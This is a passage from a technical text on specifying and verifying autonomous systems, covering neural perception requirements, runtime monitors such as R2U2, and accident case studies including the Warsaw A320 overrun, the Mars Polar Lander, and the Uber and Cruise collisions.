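This requirement is much weaker than "recognise every person in every image", and it shows which errors matter. Missing somebody from 50 metres up is harmless. If misses were independent, a network that missed people in half of all images would miss somebody 30 times in a row about once in a billion landings. But they won't be independent, because a child whose coat matches the pad may be hard to see in all 30 images.

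*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with networks that only sometimes meet such a demand. It replaces the network with a table that gives the probability of each output for each true state of the system. Engineers can then calculate how likely the whole system is to fail. In the case study of a taxiing aircraft, the network performed very differently in bright and dark conditions. An average over such conditions can be misleading. Suppose the drone's network fails on 1 landing in 1,000 by day and 1 in 10 at night. If a tenth of landings are at night, the average failure rate is about 1%, which understates the night rate by a factor of about ten.

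The derivation gives exact heights and times, but the demand still includes the undefined condition "when somebody is on the pad". To test it, people have to label images and choose which conditions to test separately, and both tasks depend on their judgement of what counts as being on the pad.

### Using human eyesight as the standard

Hu and colleagues use people as the reference. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either. They turn this into a requirement in three steps:

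1. Measure how much an alteration, such as added frost, degrades an image. The measure is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and otherwise 1 minus a published score for image quality.
2. Show altered images to people and find the largest change that doesn't affect their performance. About 2,000 people took part, in tests with eight kinds of alteration. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for giving correct answers and 0.91 for giving the same answer as before.
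3. Require the network to be at least as accurate on images altered up to the first limit as on the originals, and to keep its answers the same up to the second.

These limits allow far larger changes than local robustness does. Hu and colleagues print eight altered pictures of cars as examples. People recognise them easily, but ResNet50, a widely used network, failed on three. Hu and colleagues report that their checks on 13 networks found weaknesses that existing methods missed.

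Both requirements compare a network only with itself. A network that answers "no person" to every image could meet both, because frost changes none of its answers and needn't lower its accuracy. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on clear images, which again depends on labels. Apart from that, the judgement now depends on the participants' eyesight and the list of alterations. The eight alterations that Hu and colleagues tested change things like brightness, blur and noise across the picture, so they don't cover a person half hidden behind a parcel.

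### Generating images that match a description

Mozumder and colleagues, whose group includes the Matthew Dwyer of the specification patterns, split a requirement in two. One of theirs states that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The part after "shall" is exact, because it only means that the acceleration output is at most zero. They don't attempt to define the part before it over pixels, and train a model to produce images of it instead:

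1. Software labels the training images with terms from a glossary, such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane".
2. The researchers select the images whose labels fit the condition and use them to adjust Flux, a large general-purpose image generator.
3. The adjusted generator produces new images of the condition. The network under test processes them, and a program checks its outputs.

The researchers tried this on 23 requirements for handwritten digits, faces, animals and driving, and report that the generated images frequently matched their descriptions. If a driving network accelerates on an image that doesn't match its description, the network may have done nothing wrong, so somebody has to look at the image before reporting a fault. The researchers also used other trained networks to judge whether images matched, and those networks can make mistakes too.

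The exact half of a requirement can also be wrong. Mozumder and colleagues want every violation to be a genuine breach of Virginia's traffic law, so they make their conditions stricter than the law's. But one requirement says the network must accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane, even if a pedestrian is in the road. The rule against accelerating within 10 metres of a vehicle ahead could also fail a car that moves off normally in a queue, because the two-second gap they refer to is shorter than 10 metres below 18 km/h.

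Here the labelling software and the image generator now determine what each label covers. The labels for the driving images describe a simulated town, so "vehicle" covers only the vehicles that the simulator's developers drew. *CAMUS* proposes deliberately relying on the simulator's definitions. A simulator stores a pedestrian as an entry with a position, so engineers can state properties about these entries and let the simulator produce the pixels.

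*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes a second network part of the specification. Engineers train this network only to recognise stop signs, then try to prove that whenever it reports one, the driving network responds correctly. Regulators might one day publish such reference networks. The proof is exact, but the property still holds if both networks fail to detect a stop sign covered in stickers.

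### Temporal logic over learned representations

The methods so far mostly test a network before use. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a robot while it works. The method uses an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together.

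To define the proposition "the gripper is empty", an engineer supplies reference pictures of an empty gripper. The proposition is true when the distance between the current image's embedding and the nearest reference is at most a threshold ε. The usual operators then work as in LTL. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The formula G(empty) fails at the fourth image, in which the gripper has grasped an object.

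Everything depends on ε, which the researchers set from recordings with known answers. One method picks the value that best balances missed detections and false alarms. Another, called conformal calibration, limits the misses. With 40 recordings and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. In each recording, take the images in which the proposition is really true and note the largest distance among them.
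2. Sort the 40 distances from smallest to largest.
3. Set ε to number ⌈0.9 × 41⌉ = 37 in the list.

In a new recording from the same conditions, there is then at least a 90% chance that the monitor recognises every image in which the proposition is true. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and it no longer applies if the conditions change.

In the results below, precision is the share of the monitor's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases it detected.

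| Proposition | Precision | Recall | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car at its goal, balanced ε | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
| The same, conformal ε | 0.79 | 0.93 | 98.5% |
| Simulated car near an obstacle, balanced ε | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |
| The same, conformal ε | 0.70 | 0.92 | 96.5% |
| Real robot arm holding an object | 0.72 | 0.75 | 70.1% |
| Real robot arm has released the object | 0.16 | 1.00 | 16.3% |

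The 98.6% accuracy is not much better than the roughly 95% that a monitor would have achieved by always outputting "no", since the precision and recall imply that the car was at its goal in only about 5% of the images. Conformal calibration reduced missed detections of the goal but not of the obstacle, where a miss is more dangerous.

The last row shows a failure, because a recall of 1.00 with so few correct judgements means that the monitor reported a release in nearly every image. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. They also report that the monitor recognised the sequence "hold, then release" in every recording. But if "released" is almost always true, the second half of the sequence is nearly certain to be satisfied, much as in a vacuous pass.

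The method did better on five other recordings of real robots, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.81. A small vision-language model from 2024, which answered questions about the same images, scored 0.39. Five recordings is a very small sample, and newer models might do much better.

For R4, the engineers would supply pictures of people on landing pads. What counts as a person would then depend on the pictures they choose, the labels they use to set ε, and what the encoder learned to treat as similar. The encoder may place a crouching child closer to a picture of a parcel than to any picture of a standing adult. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret these propositions.

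### What engineers report

All four methods need somebody to choose suitable images, and interviews suggest that companies find this hard to specify. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with ten people, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Eight worked at five companies in telecommunications, car making, automated driving, industrial cameras and the optimisation of neural networks. The other two were academics with industry experience. The researchers grouped the answers into 17 problems and report how many people raised each of the main ones.

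| Problem | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| No requirements for how varied or complete the data should be | 6 |
| Safety standards with no suitable guidance on machine learning | 5 |
| No clear measures or limits for a monitor to check | 5 |
| No guidelines for selecting training data | 4 |
| A network whose inner workings they couldn't see | 4 |
| An unclear operational design domain | 3 |

One developer, whose team had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions", asked, "What does that mean?" Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. These are specification questions because the proportions influence what the network learns, but teams often answer them out of habit.

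Monitors raise similar questions. Networks usually output a confidence score, but the interviewees didn't know how high a score was high enough, or how scores related to correctness. One said their team couldn't look inside the network because the supplier wouldn't reveal the details. This obstacle is commercial, so better logic won't remove it. Another objected that companies now rely on the monitor alone for safety, when safety should come from the monitor and the network together.

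The counts show that these problems exist in some companies, but not how common they are. The conversations were loosely structured, so the seven people who didn't mention an unclear design domain may not have thought of it. The companies' contacts proposed the interview candidates, and 7 of the 15 quotations in the results come from one person who works on automated driving. Interviews also can't establish whether better data requirements would have prevented any failures, because nobody compared projects with and without such requirements. The complaint about standards may be partly out of date, since ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles, in 2024.

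Researchers in Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme drew up a broader agenda after a workshop in September 2021. Its ten open problems include how to specify human behaviour, how to handle incomplete specifications, and which standards could apply to systems that keep learning in use. The examples include a drone that meets a situation its training didn't cover, and medical software that appears to detect COVID-19 in X-rays but relies on irrelevant features of the images. The medical software may match labels that are all correct and still have learned something other than what the doctors meant. The researchers leave formalisation for later because they think people first need to understand better what to specify. The agenda is useful for choosing research topics, but it reflects what a group of specialists considered important and doesn't measure how often these problems cause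 harm.

### General-purpose AI

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a safety specification for AI systems that can attempt almost any task. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that a proof holds only for the model, and that nobody can model people and their surroundings accurately enough to prove anything as broad as "causes no harm". The critics seem right about such a broad specification, because "harm" is even harder to define than "person" and people would disagree more about the labels. Their objection is weaker against a narrow specification, such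 as limits on the voltages in a power grid that an AI system controls. The results reported at the 2025 seminar, such as Komendantskaya's for a simple car, were narrower still. At the same seminar, Taylor Johnson presented both what to verify about a system like ChatGPT and how to verify it as open problems, and suggested starting with OLMo2 1B, a small language model whose code, data and weights are public.

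## Accidents and faults traced to specifications

When a machine has caused harm, investigators can compare what it did with what its specification required. The delivery drone illustrates four possible findings.

| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| A requirement was missing | The drone lands on a child because nobody wrote R4 |
| A requirement was written but wrong | Somebody typed 600 instead of 60 in R1, and the battery dies after two minutes |
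| An assumption about the world failed | A headwind slows the descent, and the drone lands too late although its software met S |
| The requirement was right and the system broke it | The software crashes, and the drone hovers past its deadline |

Three of the four findings are specification failures. The exception is when a system breaks a correct requirement. A missing requirement can be hard to tell from a failed assumption, because engineers could always have written another rule for the case in which the assumption fails. If the written requirements would have prevented the harm had the assumption been true, the failure can be classed as a failed assumption. One accident can also involve several kinds of failure.

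### Errors found before launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. All of them could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the weakness in the project's working methods that made the human error likely.

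In about half of the cases (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. In other cases it left out an operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or interacted wrongly with another component. Sometimes a condition or limit had the wrong value, like the drone's 600 seconds. Faults of this last type had a 73% chance of being safety-related.

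The interface faults came mostly from poor communication between teams. For the other faults, the main human error was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type.

These results do not show that specifications caused most of the errors. Some errors may have come from programmers misunderstanding correct requirements, which is not a specification failure. The "nearly half" is the clearest evidence of specification failure, but it is a share of only some of the errors. The sample also contains only errors that survived until late testing. Programmers can catch many coding mistakes earlier with tests based on the requirements, but those tests cannot check for a requirement that nobody wrote. Missing requirements therefore probably account for a larger share of this sample than of all the errors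 the programmers made.

Later NASA sources report similar findings. A review described in a NASA article (2013) found 130 root causes of software problems. Most came from a poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do and how it was designed, not from coding errors. Prokop (2024), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, attributes 40% of the errors she studied to missing code. This category is broader than missing requirements because a programmer can also leave out something the specification requires.

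### Anomalies in flight

*Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) analysed 199 critical anomaly reports from the operation of seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Operators file a report whenever a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly, so the reports include near misses and some correct behaviour. Two analysts separately classified every report by what people were doing at the time, what triggered the anomaly, what the project changed afterwards and how. They then resolved the differences between their classifications.

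The most common remedy was a change to procedures or documentation, in 31% of cases. Projects changed the ground software in 23% and the flight software in 22%. About a third of the 44 changes to flight software involved a new requirement, either to handle a rare event or to compensate for hardware that had failed or fallen short. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, a related paper on these changes, reports that surprisingly few of them corrected a requirement that had been wrong from the start. Most of the new requirements therefore suggest that a requirement had been missing or, where hardware had worn out, that an assumption had failed.

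A procedure is also a kind of requirement, for people instead of software. In 41 cases the remedy was a new or updated procedure. Adding the roughly 15 new flight software requirements gives about 56 of the 199 anomalies, or 28%, in which a written instruction was absent or inadequate. In eight other cases the software behaved correctly and the operator's expectation was wrong.

Only 18% of the anomalies happened during critical phases such as launch, entry into orbit or landing. A third had an unusual trigger, such as a hardware failure, a special procedure or a recovery from an earlier fault. Lutz and Mikulski blame the complexity of the software, its changing environment and the novelty of some activities. The percentages may not apply to drones or cars, because all seven missions came from one laboratory and were chosen partly for their good records, and three of them supplied 149 of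 the reports.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The aircraft had two braking devices that worked only when its computers judged it to be on the ground. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. They could rise only if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, needed both shock absorbers to be compressed. With *left* and *right* for the two shock absorbers, the rule for the reversers is

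G(reverse → (left ∧ right)).

The rule is meant to prevent accidents like the one in 1991, when a thrust reverser deployed on a Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand and all 223 people on board died.

At Warsaw the crew had heard warnings of wind shear and added 20 knots to their approach speed. The aircraft was banking slightly to the right against the crosswind, and its right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers were locked out, and the crew could not override this. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

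The braking logic worked as specified, but it relied on an assumption that failed. Like K1 and K2 in the drone's landing argument, it assumed that an aircraft on the runway will quickly have its weight on both legs or its wheels up to speed. The aircraft later slowed at about 2 m/s². By a rough calculation, if it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have needed about 1,900 metres to stop, and it had 2,030 metres of runway left. That margin is too small to be sure that it would have stopped on the runway, especially on a wet surface.

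The official investigation identified the crew's decisions as the main cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. A slower approach or an earlier touchdown would have made the delay harmless. The rule also has no obvious correction. Letting a lighter load unlock the reversers would make them respond sooner after a soft landing, but it would also make it easier for a false signal to unlock them in the air.

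### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the software was to shut down the engines. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the lander probably shut them down too early. The jolt of the legs unfolding, more than a kilometre up, could produce a false touchdown signal. The software would have stored this signal and shut down the engines once the lander was 40 metres above the surface. Spaceflight Now gives the resulting impact speed as about 50 miles an hour.

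The lander sent no data during its descent, so SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but does not rule out other causes.

The system engineers had anticipated part of the problem. They required the software to start reading the sensors early, which kept the processor load constant, but not to use the readings until the lander was close to the ground. The software requirements kept the early readings but left out the restriction on using them. They called for a landing signal after one sensor had indicated touchdown at two readings in a row, and did not state when those readings had to occur.

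Let *contact* be true when a sensor has just given two such readings, *near* when the lander is within 40 metres of the ground, and *cut* when the software shuts down the engines. The program followed this rule:

G(cut ↔ (near ∧ O contact))

The operator O looks backwards and means "now or at some earlier moment". A corrected rule drops it:

G(cut ↔ (near ∧ contact))

Under the first rule, a false signal at any height shuts down the engines at 40 metres, whereas the second requires the signal to be present when the lander is already near the ground.

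The software requirement was written down, but it was wrong. This could also count as a failed assumption, because the first rule is harmless if the sensors respond only to the ground. However, tests of the legs had already produced false signals, so the project had evidence against that assumption.

Several checks available in the 1990s would have missed the error. Both rules are satisfiable, and both are realizable because the software controls *cut*. Model checking could have found the error, but only if the engineers had modelled the possibility of false sensor signals, which the software requirements left out. The checker would then have returned a counterexample in which the engines stop in mid-air. Without false signals in the model, the two rules behave identically.

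Two other checks had a better chance of catching the fault. The first was one of Leveson's completeness criteria, which concerns how old a reading may be when the software uses it. She and her colleagues had published a version of it by 1991. Applying it to *contact* would have forced somebody to decide whether a signal from a minute earlier still counted. The second check was a full test of the descent. According to the JPL board, the project tested the leg deployment while the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly. After correcting the wiring, the engineers repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the leg deployment.

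In 2001 Mark Blackburn and colleagues wrote the touchdown requirements as tables similar to those of SCR, generated tests from them, and reported finding the fault in less than 24 hours. However, they already knew which part of the software was under suspicion, while an engineer in 1998 had a whole spacecraft to check and no particular reason to start with the legs.

Two small probes, Deep Space 2, travelled with the lander and also disappeared. JPL lists four plausible explanations, one of which is that the probes, which were meant to bury themselves in the soil, bounced off a hard surface such as ice. The project considered ice unlikely, so it neither required the probes to survive landing on it nor tested whether they could. The board also thought ice unlikely but could not rule it out. Nobody can classify the loss without knowing its cause. Hitting ice would mean that an assumption failed,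 but another of the four explanations, that the batteries broke on impact, may mean only that the probes did not meet a correct requirement.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated with access to the car's data.

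The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. At its speed of about 19 metres per second, hard braking would have stopped it within 30 metres. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software predicted that pedestrians would cross only near a crossing. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

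That is a missing requirement. Arizona law covers the case, since drivers there must take care to avoid pedestrians on any part of the road. A coverage check of the predictions could have found the omission. The software already distinguished pedestrians from other road users, and places near a crosswalk from places away from one, so a table of the combinations would have had an empty cell for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. This gap was simpler than the one in the drone example, where the vocabulary had no term for the child on the landing pad.

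A second rule, which was written but wrong, made the software hold back hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms and expected the human operator to step in. In this crash, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up nearly all the remaining time.

Finally, the operator broke a correct requirement. Uber forbade its operators to use their phones while the car was moving, but she was watching a video on hers. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The statement of probable cause does not mention that the specification had also failed.

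Uber later changed the software to account for pedestrians who cross anywhere, to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake without the delay. It reported that the new version, in a simulation of the same encounter, began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and it covered only a crash that the company's engineers had certainly studied.

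### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise commissioned an investigation, in which engineers from the consultancy Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another accident, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car.

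Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, it described staying put as the desired response to such a collision. On Cruise's account, the requirement was right and the system broke it by misjudging the collision. But the designers could also have required the car to remain stationary after any collision until it had established that nobody was underneath. With that rule, confusing a frontal impact with a side impact would not have led the car to move. The event can therefore be traced both to a broken requirement to stay put after this kind of collision and to a missing requirement to check for people under the car.

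Cruise also affected whether regulators learned of the second movement. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later and said that Cruise had not initially disclosed the pull-over. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that omitted the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Investigators with only that report would have had no reason to examine the rule for pulling over.

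### Recalls of driverless cars

In the United States, a recall of driverless cars usually involves a software update and a report to NHTSA. Recent reports describe quite different failures.

| Company and date | Cars | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Two of them hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
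| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing |
| Zoox, December 2025 | 332 | Crossed the centre line near junctions |

The pickup case is the easiest to classify. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck were persistently facing different directions. The software had, in effect, treated a vehicle's orientation as its direction of travel.

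The school bus fault is harder to trace to a specification. Traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a bus whose red lights are flashing and to wait until the lights go off or the bus moves. According to the recall report, Waymo's cars could slow down or stop and then drive on while the lights were still flashing. This resembles the drone that lands on time and immediately takes off again. A rule such as G(red → F stopped) would permit it, because it requires a stop but not a wait. The cars may equally have had the right rule and failed to detect the lights. After an incident in Atlanta in September 2025, which prompted NHTSA's investigation, Waymo said that the lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's position. The public documents describe how the cars behaved but not the rule they followed, so an outsider can't tell whether the rule was missing, wrong or violated.

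Much of the evidence came from outside Waymo. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations recorded by cameras on its buses. Waymo updated its software that month, but the district reported further violations, so the update evidently did not fix everything. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. A less visible mistake on a road without a camera might have been recorded only in Waymo's own logs.

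These records can't show how often specifications fail, because agencies investigate deaths, lost spacecraft and violations that somebody filmed. They have no file on the landings in which the A320's rule correctly kept a reverser locked in the air. The recall reports give the number of cars affected, but not how many times those cars waited correctly for a stopped school bus. An estimate based on bus drivers' counts is that human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, a regulator would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

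## Specifications on board: monitors and fault diagnosis

After those accidents, investigators compared recorded data with what each machine should have done. A runtime monitor makes the same comparison while the machine is running, when there may be time to act on the result. Unlike a model checker, it checks only one, unfinished trace.

### From a formula to a monitor

Suppose a monitor for R1 gets one reading a second, and the drone's battery goes low in flight at second 100. The monitor may have to wait until second 160 to determine whether the drone met R1 for second 100. If the drone touches down at second 130, the monitor can give a verdict at that point for every second from 100 to 130. While the battery isn't low, the verdict is immediate, because R1 then requires nothing.

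Some monitors give no output until they have a verdict, while others answer "true", "false" or "unknown" at every step. If the drone never lands, their outputs for second 100 are:

| Time | Monitor that waits for a verdict | Monitor that answers every second |
|---|---|---|
| Second 100 | No output | Unknown |
| Second 159 | No output | Unknown |
| Second 160 | False | False |

The "unknown" at second 159 is useful because other software can combine it with the time remaining and act before the deadline passes. Schumann and colleagues also point out that many traditional monitors report only failures. If a rule requires an event between steps 3 and 2,005 and the event occurs at step 5, such a monitor never reports that the rule was satisfied.

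Waiting takes memory. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, describe a monitor that keeps a queue with one cell for each undecided moment. For F[0,60] landed, it does the following every second:

1. Add a cell marked "maybe" for the new second, which moves every older cell back one place.
2. If the drone is on the ground, change every "maybe" in the last 61 cells to "true".
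3. If the drone is in the air, look only at the cell from 60 seconds ago. If it is still "maybe", change it to "false".
4. Remove the cell before that one, whose verdict is now final, and output the verdict.

The queue needs 62 cells, counting the one about to be removed. Each cell holds one of three values, which takes two bits, so the queue takes 124 bits. At 20 readings a second, roughly the rate of the Swift's data, the queue would need 1,202 cells. Hebballi and colleagues designed a chip for formulas with up to 16 propositions and time limits of up to 256 steps. They estimate it would occupy 0.55 square millimetres and process 1.25 billion readings a second. R1 would fit on this chip at one reading a second, but not at 20.

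A monitor written specially for R1 could work with just one counter for the seconds since the oldest unanswered warning, like the one in the realizability game. General tools can't rely on this shortcut. Many software monitors keep a table with a row for each time step and a column for each part of the formula. Other tools give each operator its own small monitor and connect these to match the formula's structure, or translate the formula into a timed automaton.

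### Formulas that never get a verdict

R1's deadline limits the wait. Without deadlines, a monitor may wait forever.

| Formula | Can a finite trace prove it true? | Can a finite trace prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| F landed | Yes, with one touchdown | No |
| G pad | No | Yes, with one moment without a free pad |
| G(low → F landed) | No | No |

The last formula is the translation that omits the deadline in the owner's sentence. A monitor for it would return "unknown" on every flight, because a hovering drone may still land, and a drone that has always landed so far may later hover forever.

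A formula is monitorable if a monitor can usefully check it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) notes that researchers define this in several competing ways. A strict definition requires every violation to show up in some finite trace, so G pad is monitorable but F landed isn't. A looser one requires only that, after any finite trace, some continuation would produce a final verdict. F landed meets this definition because a touchdown is always possible, but G(low → F landed) meets neither.

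NASA's R2U2 avoids the problem by giving every temporal operator a time limit no later than the end of the mission. On a 30-minute flight, `F landed` becomes `F[0,1800] landed`, which always gets a verdict. But that verdict may not come until the flight is over, so a low-battery rule still needs its own, shorter deadline.

### R2U2: filters, observers and probabilities

*R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) describes a monitoring system that grew out of work at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013. The name stands for "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit". "Realizable" here means that the system can express useful rules and run on real aircraft, not that it can win a game against the environment. "Responsive" means that it reports within a time engineers can calculate beforehand. "Unobtrusive" means that it doesn't alter the aircraft's behaviour or timing or use up its power, weight or data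 capacity. Because the Swift already had its flight certification, R2U2 could read from the aircraft's data bus but not write to it.

Data pass through three layers:

1. Filters prepare the signals. A smoothing filter removes noise. A Kalman filter predicts each reading from a simplified model of the aircraft, and a sudden growth in the prediction error suggests a failing sensor. A test then turns the number into true or false, such as "the voltage is below 14.2 volts". For a camera, this test could compare an image's embedding with reference pictures.
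2. Temporal observers check the formulas. R2U2 builds two for each future-time formula, one that outputs a verdict as soon as the data allow and one that answers "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step.
3. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each, combines the verdicts and calculates how likely each fault is.

A Bayesian network can also model time, but this takes much more computation. In *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Kulkarni and Schumann recommend leaving durations and sequences to R2U2's observers, so that an ordinary network can handle the rest of the diagnosis. They demonstrate this on a drone's electric motor system.

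R2U2 runs as software or on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. They can load new formulas without redesigning the circuits, even during a mission. Running both versions side by side helps check the monitor itself, because hardware and software tend to fail in different ways. Rozier and Schumann had proofs that the algorithms were correct, but in 2017 they called both versions research prototypes. Nobody had yet extensively validated that the programs matched the algorithms.

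### Rules for checking a machine in flight

Rozier's five groups of runtime rules are easier to compare as formulas. The first four examples come from Rozier and Schumann, and the last is one of Rozier's own examples, rewritten in symbols.

| Group | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | The battery voltage stays between 20 and 26.5 | G(20 ≤ voltage ≤ 26.5) |
| Rates | The aircraft climbs at no more than 150 feet a minute and descends at no more than 200 | G(−200 ≤ climb rate ≤ 150) |
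| Relationships | If the nose stays up for 20 seconds, the aircraft is climbing at some point in the first 2 | G(G[0,20] nose up → F[0,2] climbing) |
| Control sequences | After a take-off command, the aircraft reaches 600 feet within 40 seconds | G(take-off → F[0,40] altitude ≥ 600) |
| Consistency | The flight computer and the autopilot have the same next waypoint | G(waypoint 1 = waypoint 2) |

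The rate rule conflicts with the take-off rule. At 150 feet a minute, an aircraft gains only 100 feet in 40 seconds, so unless the runway is at an altitude of about 500 feet, every take-off will violate one of the two rules. A satisfiability check on the formulas alone would miss this, because it treats climb rate and altitude as unrelated numbers. To catch the conflict, engineers would have to add a formula that connects them. The same limits appeared in the 2013 paper, which describes its numbers as illustrations only, so the conflict probably never affected an aircraft.

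Most of these rules would be of little use at design time. Designers usually assume in their models that the altimeter works and that two computers agree on the waypoint, but on board those assumptions are what most need checking. Rozier observes that R2U2's specifications don't follow the established patterns, which describe design-time specifications written purely in temporal logic.

A violation of R1 becomes certain only when the 60 seconds are over, and by then the battery may be empty. The engineers might add an on-board rule with a limit of 40 seconds, which would raise the alarm 20 seconds before the real deadline. This limit would be wrong as a design requirement, because the owner accepts a landing after 50 seconds.

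Runtime rules also have to tolerate noise. In the 2013 version of a rule for the Swift, the altimeter had to show a gain in height within two seconds of any positive reading of vertical speed. By 2017, the rule applied only after the vertical speed had stayed positive for five seconds, so a brief spike no longer triggered it.

### Six formulas and five possible faults

The best-documented diagnosis with R2U2 concerns the Swift's fluxgate magnetometer, which measures the strength and direction of the Earth's magnetic field. During a flight test, a problem disrupted data transmissions to the ground, and the aircraft was grounded for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause. Two components had mismatched configurations, so internal buffers overflowed and more and more of the magnetometer's data packets arrived corrupted.

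The monitoring team wrote six formulas, S1 to S6. Rozier and Schumann give four of them:

- S1: between 63 and 66 packets arrive each second.
- S2: there is no more than one bad packet every 30 seconds.
- S3: bad packets don't appear to be getting more frequent.
- S5: when the aircraft rotates, the magnetometer registers the movement, with a few exceptions allowed.

The verdicts feed a Bayesian network that covers five possible faults. The magnetometer may have failed, its transmitter may be overloaded or making errors, or the receiver in the flight computer may be getting data too fast or too slowly. One symptom can fit several faults. If packets are missing but those that arrive show the aircraft turning correctly, the fault is more likely in the transmission than in the magnetic sensor.

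Rozier and Schumann report that R2U2 diagnosed the problem in real time when run on the recorded flight data, and could have avoided the delay. But the team chose this case because it already knew what had gone wrong. The test shows that R2U2 can express and recognise such a fault, which is easier than recognising one nobody has seen before.

In further tests, the network separated the causes in most scenarios, but it couldn't distinguish a failed magnetometer from a receiver that wasn't getting the data it needed. Rozier and Schumann propose to resolve this by assigning the magnetometer a higher prior probability of failure. The diagnosis would then be right more often, but the change adds no evidence about the particular aircraft, so the network would misdiagnose the rarer receiver fault.

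Some of the published formulas also don't match their English descriptions. In English, S5 means that the magnetometer should not miss the aircraft's movement more than three times, with each miss within 100 seconds of another, but the formula already forbids the third miss. Whether S2 matches depends on what the packet counter counts. If it counts bad packets in the current second, the formula allows one every other second, which is 15 in 30 seconds instead of one. If it counts them over the past 30 seconds, the formula and the English roughly agree. An engineer can settle this only with a written designation of the counter, like the one the drone needs for *low*.

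### How much one alarm proves

Suppose a fault is present on 1% of flights. A monitor raises the alarm on 95% of the flights with the fault and on 5% of those without it. In 10,000 flights, 100 have the fault and 95 of these set off the alarm. Of the other 9,900, 495 also set it off. The probability that an alarm is genuine is therefore

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

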